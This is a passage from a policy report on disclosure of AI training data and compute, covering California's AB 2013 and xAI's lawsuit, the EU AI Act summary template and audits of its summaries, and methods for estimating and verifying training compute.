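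Anthropic's wording is even less informative. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes the company's page as describing datasets of "billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia content. Johnston believes this understates the true size by four to six orders of magnitude, noting that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

The lower end of that estimate looks right. In the EU, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Anthropic's latest public model when Johnston wrote was Claude Opus 4.7, so the two documents do not describe quite the same data. But Anthropic is very unlikely to have gone from a few billion tokens to over 10 trillion between the two models. The California wording, "billions", is technically true of 10 trillion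 tokens but useless as a measure of dataset size.

xAI has posted a page too, although it is suing to overturn the law. Johnston describes it and OpenAI's as similarly vague, and thinks Anthropic's may be the best of the three. Accounts of Google's compliance differ. Davis+Gilbert reports that Google had posted its documentation by 1 January 2026, whereas Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), dated 16 January, notes a lack of documentation from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. If lawyers who advise on the statute could not agree on whether Google had complied, members of the public would probably struggle to find the page as well.

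Goodwin expected other developers to model their pages on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Any that did would have had little reason to state a number. Because developers must post before each release, the law could have produced a dated entry for every new model. But a general page like OpenAI's adds only one undated, unbounded point to a trend series.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow.

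The trade-secret argument is mainly about which datasets a company uses. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* summarises xAI's claim that if OpenAI learned xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and vice versa. This argument has some force for dataset names and sources but much less for size, since knowing that a rival used more than 10 trillion tokens does not tell a company what to buy. xAI itself published that range in July 2026, in the EU summary for Grok 4.5.

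Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates xAI's property claim into two. The first is that California is appropriating xAI's trade secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won on this basis, and doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a secret at all. For example, a developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how.

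xAI's second property claim is that the law interferes with its secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic damage, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret. Hattingh thinks California has good answers on all three, but sees some points in xAI's favor. Companies cannot now choose to avoid a duty that reaches back to 2022, and the public's interest in training data is less immediate than its interest in the ingredients of food. Disclosure to regulators alone might also meet part of that interest.

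The size requirement is unclear in practice, whatever the legal merit of the vagueness claim. A company reporting its number of data points in good faith has to decide for itself what to count and how precisely.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in an order dated 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The order found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Loring, 2026). The California Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win" and promised to keep defending the law (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

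xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its brief contends that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI argues that the judge recognised this as insufficient but turned the company down anyway, speculating that the state might prove something better later. When the bill was before the legislature, a California State Assembly committee analysis gave it a more practical purpose, which was to let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use.

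Several groups have since filed briefs supporting the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about generative AI, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. In July, CAIDP expected the appeals court to issue an opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). The March order appears to be the latest ruling.

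If xAI wins, researchers will lose very little evidence about dataset size, because the disclosures developers have posted contain little of it. The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Hattingh explains that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific facts than for general ones, and a compute total is far more specific than a high-level summary of data. If a court held that requiring even the summary takes a company's property, a state would have a weak case for making developers publish compute totals. A rule requiring confidential reports to a regulator would be easier to defend.

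### The EU template and its size bands

The AI Act's summary has a fixed form. European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has the developer tick one of three boxes for each type of data:

| Type of data | Bottom band | Middle band | Top band | Width of middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 10,000-fold |
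| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | 100-fold |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | 100-fold |

For text, a developer can instead give an approximate size in another unit. It can also add comments, for example on how it converted its data into tokens.

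In other respects the form suits a trend series much better than California's law. Developers enter the model's exact name, the date they placed it on the EU market and the latest date of data collection. If the model is a modified version of another, they must name the original and link to its summary where one is available. Several models can share a summary only if its content would be identical for all of them.

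The Commission deliberately chose wide bands. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", and the AI Office has presented it as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the summary, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling for broad ranges.

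The text bands were already out of date when the Commission published them. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected eleven early summaries and found that even Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the top band, along with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are also in the top band, and xAI selected the top band for all four types of data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

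Nearly all older models would have fallen in the middle band. GPT-3 and Chinchilla would both have been there, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. A chart of frontier models by text band would therefore show a single step up sometime after 2022 and then stay flat, however much the datasets grew.

A dataset could grow for more than a decade without leaving the middle band, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If compute rises fivefold a year and developers split the increase evenly between larger models and more data, datasets grow about 2.2-fold a year and would take more than eleven years to cross the band. With tenfold bands, a dataset would move up a band roughly every three years, so disclosures would show the growth, though slowly.

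Adding bands above 10 trillion would add little burden for developers, because the Code of Practice's confidential form already calls for a far more precise figure. Maynard expects pressure for finer bands, or for an actual number, to grow as more frontier models fall into the top band. A tenfold range would reveal very little about a developer's strategy, though developers might object on that ground.

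### The audit of EU summaries

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), at Trinity College Dublin, has tried to find and grade every summary. It devised its own method because, as Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) explain, the AI Office's guidance does not include a way for outsiders to judge whether a summary is transparent and useful enough. The lab gives each summary two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent. The usefulness grade depends on whether people affected by the training, such as copyright holders, could understand the process and act on what they read.

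Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March 2026 that AIAL had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By 7 August, days after enforcement began, AIAL had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. It judged that another 20 models lacked a required summary, not counting older models that have until 2027. The summaries typically received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

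By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The number of summaries had doubled since August, but the share of entries on the lab's two lists that had one went from about 66% to 63%. Both shares depend on the lab's preliminary judgement of which models need a summary, and on its ability to find the summaries.

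These are some of the December grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small European and open-source developers earned nearly all the best grades. Missing summaries include those for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and four of IBM's Granite models. IBM's missing summaries are surprising given its high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they suggest that general openness does not guarantee that a company files this form. In August, the lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have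 summaries too.

Most of the faults the lab describes concern the written answers. Developers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and as of August the lab had found no developer that listed the specific websites it crawled. The size question is harder to evade because a developer has to tick one of three boxes. But a high or low grade doesn't indicate whether the developer ticked the correct box. Maynard points out that nobody outside the company confirms any of the answers.

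Two of the problems do affect a data series. There is no official register, so the lab had to search for many of the documents. For example, OpenAI keeps its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. Companies also group models differently. Google published one summary for a whole family of models, despite significant differences in how it trained them, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. A count or average across summaries would therefore treat each of Anthropic's models as its own entry but combine several of Google's.

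Euractiv covered the August results and included responses from developers and the AI Office. Its headline said "half-hearted data disclosures" had put AI labs at odds with the EU. The lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is now investigating whether developers have complied. The Commission could use that investigation to obtain missing summaries, but it could not require a developer to report dataset size more precisely than the template does.

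### From a size band to a compute range

A reader who knows a model's parameter count can turn its text band into a range of training compute. For a dense model with 200 billion parameters that goes through its data once, the middle band gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

at the bottom, and

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

at the top. The upper figure is ten thousand times the lower one. By comparison, the margin on an estimate that Epoch AI labels "Speculative" spans about 900-fold from end to end. The weakest outside estimate is therefore better than an exact parameter count combined with the middle band.

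The top band gives only a minimum for training compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a minimum can show that a model has passed a legal threshold. A dense model with at least 167 billion parameters trained on more than 10 trillion tokens must have passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To make the same inference for the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, a reader would need to know that the model has at least 1.67 trillion parameters.

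The developers of the largest models do not publish parameter counts, and the template does not ask for them. The range shifts in proportion to whatever number the reader assumes:

| Parameters used for each token | Compute implied by the middle band (FLOP) | Compute implied by the top band (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 to 1.8 × 10^23 | Over 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Over 1.2 × 10^25 |
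| 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^26 | Over 1.2 × 10^26 |

Open models are the exception, but their developers often publish token counts too, in which case the band adds nothing. For Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, the top band would imply only a minimum of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas the published token count gives the total directly.

The D in the formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The template asks for the size of the data after filtering and before training, so even an exact answer would not give D. If a developer trained the 200-billion-parameter model four times over on 5 trillion tokens of good text, the model would process 20 trillion tokens and training would use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is double the supposed maximum for the middle band, even though the developer had selected the correct band. A developer can also collect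 more data than it uses, so even the minimum for the top band can be too high.

The template counts images, audio and video in files or hours, so converting them to tokens requires knowing how the model divides them up. A billion images would add 250 billion tokens at 250 tokens per image, or a trillion at 1,000.

Developers may leave dynamic datasets out of the reported size, and xAI notes that it continues to refine Grok 4.5 on new data after the collection date in its summary. Pinsent Masons explains that a company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it used for the modification. A company that fine-tuned a model on 500 million tokens would therefore select the smallest size range, even if the original developer had trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens. To estimate the total, a reader would have to follow the link to the original summary and combine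 the two sizes.

Dataset size reveals least about compute in reinforcement learning. Anthropic includes the prompts and preference data from this stage in its description of Claude Opus 5's text, but most of the computation goes into the attempts the model generates in response. The template measures dataset size before training, when those attempts do not yet exist. They also seem to fall outside its category of synthetic data, which covers training on the outputs of another AI model.

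A million practice problems of 500 tokens each would add 500 million tokens to a dataset, or 0.005% of 10 trillion. If the 200-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 100 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would generate a trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, this would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten rounds of practice on the same problems would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a full pass through 10 trillion tokens of ordinary training data, without changing the reported size of the dataset.

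## Outside estimates of training compute and what official figures would add

No regulator appears to have published a developer's compute total, so public trend data still depends on outside estimates. Most of them come from Epoch AI, whose database covered more than 3,700 models in late November 2026, according to its *AI scaling* page. The estimates are fairly precise for models whose developers publish technical details, but much rougher for closed frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that the organization's data on these models is limited after early 2025.

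### How Epoch AI fills in a missing figure

Epoch AI records a developer's own figure for training compute when there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations from the model's architecture and data, as in the 6 × N × D formula. Its next choice is the hardware-based method that the EU guidelines also describe. Hardware estimates tend to be less accurate because developers seldom report utilisation, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs.

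Epoch AI's own example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. It did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

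At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute, showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. This overestimates compute for developers with better training methods, because they get higher scores from the same compute. To limit this error for leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method probably becomes harder to apply as fewer frontier developers publish compute totals, because the comparison models fall further behind the ones being estimated.

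Epoch AI's labels of "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" stand for 90% intervals. An estimate is still labelled "Confident" if utilisation is the only assumed figure. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is labelled "Likely" because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the arithmetic precision, which could change the result fourfold. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with a well-known compute total can still have a low-confidence label.

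### How much developers still disclose

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to be the one from December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the compute used to build the model, including experiments
- how long the final run took
- the type and amount of hardware
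- who provided the computing power
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divides compute among its teams

If a company disclosed its hardware and the length of its training run, outsiders could use them to estimate the compute, even if the company withheld the total.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop is an unreliable measure of growing secrecy because the index's researchers rewrote the indicators between the two editions and made several harder to satisfy. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, provides clearer evidence. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, along with energy and carbon figures. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

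Companies have also become less willing to answer the researchers' questions. In 2024, several disclosed their FLOP totals for the first time in reports they prepared for the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, which includes size. For those companies' models, outsiders usually lack both the parameter count (N in the formula) and the compute total.

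Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since offered a different kind of disclosure. It proposes three public measures, including how a lab allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of all three for Anthropic. The company also plans to have independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside. Knowing how a lab divides its compute would help outsiders interpret its total, but a percentage alone does not give the size of a training run.

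### Official figures in the public dataset

Epoch AI finds models by monitoring academic publications, press releases and online news, and some of its speculative entries rely on leaks. Its documentation does not name a regulator, or a disclosure required by AI law, as the source of any training compute figure. The *Changelog*, which records revisions to the documentation up to July 2025, does not mention official data either.

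These pages date from mid-2025, around when the EU duties began, so they are weak evidence about later additions. The notes on an individual model could also cite an official document that the general documentation doesn't mention. But those notes probably have nothing official to cite while regulators release no totals.

Epoch AI's other datasets do include some disclosures required by securities law. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts, and some AI developers' accounts now show what they spend on computing. Financial filings are therefore the main official source of public information about AI compute, although they report it in dollars.

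### Chips, power and money

With so few totals available for individual models, researchers increasingly track the resources behind them. These series have been growing at different rates:

| Series | Growth per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4-fold in 2024 and in 2025 | All the chips OpenAI uses |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | About 4-fold | Research, training and serving users |
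| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3-fold | Research, training and serving users |
| Largest single data centre | About 3.3-fold since August 2024 | One site |
| AI chips sold each quarter, by computing power | About 2.5-fold since 2024 | New chips worldwide, for any AI use |

Josh You reports the spending rates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and the chip sales come from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. All five series have grown more slowly than frontier training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's central estimate.

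Training compute cannot grow faster than chip sales indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share would reach about 80% within five years if their capacity grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold. Chip sales data therefore help show how long developers can keep expanding at the present rate, though the data do not measure any training run.

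Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is a good recent example of how researchers build these series. It covers the company's whole fleet of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct it:

1. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI thinks this most likely means the power available to computing equipment, but it gives a 10% chance that the figure also includes cooling and other uses. After allowing for rounding and other errors, its median is 1,950 megawatts.
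2. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix that Nvidia was selling, after a delay of about three months for installation.
3. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. With about three of the older generation for every two of the newer, a megawatt supports the equivalent of about 945 H100s.
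4. Multiplying 1,950 by 945 gives about 1.84 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for older and less efficient chips, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million. The two methods give similar figures for 2025 but not for 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000. They therefore imply different growth during 2025, about 4.5-fold from power and 3.2-fold from spending.

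OpenAI is also the easiest lab to estimate, because no other frontier lab has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% interval of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind. Google owns far more than that, but outsiders don't know how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

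### Financial filings

In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their filings disclosed how much they spent on compute for research and development (R&D), which let Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of it went into the models they released. The two researchers took each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars:

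cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, for example, a run of 10^25 FLOP on the H800 chips they assumed would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million. Within the ranges they considered typical for ordinary training (15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. Estimating compute from a known cost would involve the same nearly fivefold uncertainty.

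They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips often sit idle between experiments.

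Denain and Wu called stock market filings their best source so far and hoped for more from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that an amended filing in November added third-quarter results, including revenue of $17 billion.

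Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in that quarter, 77% more than Forlini's figure for the second, but its computing power did not necessarily grow as much. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reports in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) that the total included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was double the multi-year price, and Anthropic had bought no short-term capacity in the second quarter, its computing power would have risen by only about a third. A surge in spending can therefore partly reflect a shortage of chips.

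### From a company's total to one training run

Even an exact figure for a company's compute would leave the size of its largest training run very uncertain. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit, if it had run continuously for 90 days at 30% utilisation. The 8-bit figure is 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

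OpenAI could not have used all of that for one model, because it also had to serve its users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, which leaves 4 × 10^27 FLOP for R&D over the 90 days. If a single run had used all of it, the largest training runs would have roughly kept up with fivefold annual growth since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the run had used a tenth, close to the share of R&D spending that went to final runs in 2024, it would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 did. The fleet estimate therefore does not show whether growth in the largest training runs continued or stopped.

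Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in autumn 2026. If the record had grown fivefold a year, it would have exceeded 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may well have trained models that large without revealing it, or they may have put more of their compute into experiments and serving users, but public data cannot show which happened.

A company's total can also change for reasons unrelated to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some developers' models for their own cloud customers, and counting that capacity could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. Developers also use the chips months before they release the resulting model. Denain and Wu allowed for this delay by matching spending to models released one quarter later, but the delay varies by model.

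### How much more precise the trend would be

Better compute totals would make growth rates more precise by an amount that depends on the errors and on how many years separate the measurements. With two totals T years apart:

annual growth = (later total ÷ earlier total)^(1/T)

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, or 256-fold over four years. If the estimated totals at the start and end of that period are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Annual growth is the fourth root of that ratio, so it is typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.28, and the estimate would typically fall between 3.1-fold and 5.1-fold a year. If each total were typically wrong by 30% instead, the range would be 3.6-fold to 4.4-fold.

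An error of a factor of two is about what Epoch AI's "Confident" label implies, because a 90% interval is roughly 1.6 times as wide as one standard error on each side. The same calculation for the other labels gives much wider ranges:

| Standard error of each total | Roughly comparable to | Measured growth, within one standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | The EU's margin for reported totals | 3.6 to 4.4 | 3.4 to 4.7 |
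| Factor of 2 | "Confident" | 3.1 to 5.1 | 2.7 to 6.0 |
| Factor of 4 | "Likely" | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1.8 to 9.0 |
| Factor of 8 | "Speculative" | 1.9 to 8.3 | 1.2 to 13.4 |

Official figures are probably more precise than the top row suggests, since the Commission treats 30% as a limit and most reports should have smaller errors. The lower rows make outside estimates look worse than they are, because researchers normally use more than two models. Averaging four models at each end would halve the error if their errors were independent. This helps explain how Epoch AI can estimate growth since 2020 at fourfold to sixfold a year even though many of its individual estimates are poor.

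Official figures would help most in measuring recent changes, because there are few models to average and growth has had little time to outweigh the errors in the estimates. Totals with 30% errors would measure a growth rate as precisely after one year as totals with factor-of-two errors would after about 2.6 years. If growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, regulators could have good evidence of it well over a year before outside researchers did.

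Official totals for new models would not make earlier estimates more precise. GPT-4's total is speculative, so measuring growth from GPT-4 to a model released four years later would still give a range of about 2.4 to 6.8, even if the later model had an official total. Because most of that uncertainty comes from the GPT-4 estimate, a precise trend would require at least two years of official figures.

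A constant percentage error does not affect the growth rate. If every developer always overstated its compute by 40%, or Epoch AI always overestimated utilisation by the same percentage, the ratio of later to earlier totals would not change. An error that changes over time does distort the trend, as would happen if actual utilisation fell while Epoch AI kept assuming 30%.

A change of definition has the same effect. If only the later total included reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, and this doubled it, the 256-fold increase would appear as 512-fold. Over four years, the measured growth would be 4.8-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Over a single year, the same doubling would make 4-fold growth appear as 8-fold. More precise totals would not correct this, nor would data on more models if every developer changed its method at the same time. An analyst could repair the series only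 with at least one year's totals under both definitions, or with a breakdown of compute by training stage. The EU's documentation form does not include such a breakdown.

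## Can a self-reported compute total be verified?

A regulator that knew how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, could catch a compute total that was wrong by a factor of ten. To catch a 30% error, it would need detailed training logs and some reason to trust them. No regulator appears to have made either check.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that one reason to use training compute in law is that outsiders can verify it. How well they can verify it depends on whether they are checking that the developer did its arithmetic correctly, that it counted everything it should have, or that the training run happened as described.

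### Checking the arithmetic

The obvious check is to calculate the total in two ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a separate study that Heim co-wrote, recommends that developers report one estimate based on the model's parameters and tokens and another based on the hardware. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

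Among 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two estimates as the official figure, although the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean. For estimates of 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the geometric mean is 2.8 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 2.7 × 10^26. The choice hardly matters, but a standard would have to specify which mean to use.

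Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer also reports that it used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which gives 3.1 × 10^26 as well. The match looks reassuring, but it may mean nothing, because developers commonly work out utilisation from the model itself:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

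If the developer calculated utilisation from 6 × parameters × tokens, putting it into the hardware formula gives 6 × parameters × tokens again, because the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out. The hardware calculation is independent only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips.

Independent estimates of training compute can differ for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated calculations to save memory. The EU guidelines let developers count these repeated calculations or leave them out.

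Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That threshold seems too lenient, since even a threefold gap would be unusual among their 23 models.

### What honest developers might count

Honest developers are more likely to disagree about which computations to count than about the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their rule includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning but excludes failed runs, which they see as contributing to general knowledge rather than to one model.

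AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the training updates would have left out 99.8% of the computation.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much broader count that covers all the computation a developer pays for on the way to the final system, including abandoned runs and the training of "teacher" models whose outputs help train the new one. They worry that developers will exploit narrow rules to make a model look small. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs from its R1 series of reasoning models. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the cost of training R1.

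The Commission seems to have moved away from Casper and colleagues' position. They read the draft EU guidelines as counting teacher models, but the final version lets developers leave out the training of a larger "parent" model.

The table applies three rules to one invented project. The amounts are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Computation | Updates only | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
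|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running a teacher model to guide training | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 1.0 |
| A pre-training run that failed | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

A developer could honestly report any of the three totals, even though the highest is 1.9 times the lowest. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals nearly five months of growth.

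Two developers following the same proposal could report different totals for the same training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. In the example, generating attempts and running the teacher make up 18%, so a developer that includes them might report 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that omits them might report 2.3 × 10^26.

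Reused models can produce larger gaps. Suppose a company takes an open model that someone else trained with 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would normally exclude the original training compute, because records of how others built such models are often unreliable and anyone can use the models for free. The company would report 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would include the original compute, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, six times as much.

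Combining several models raises a similar problem. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten of its own models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, their compute might be added together and counted as 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, mainly because this is practical, but would reconsider if developers started using the rule to hide computation.

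The two groups also disagree about whether to count safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to cut it. Erben and colleagues object that safety and capability are hard to separate. For now, the dispute probably makes little difference to the totals. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained the model on example answers, used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Safety examples would be only part of that fine-tuning.

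Casper and colleagues' broad rule is better for identifying large projects, which is the purpose of a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues' narrower rule makes it easier to assign a total to one model, which is necessary for a trend chart. Either rule would produce a usable series if every developer followed it.

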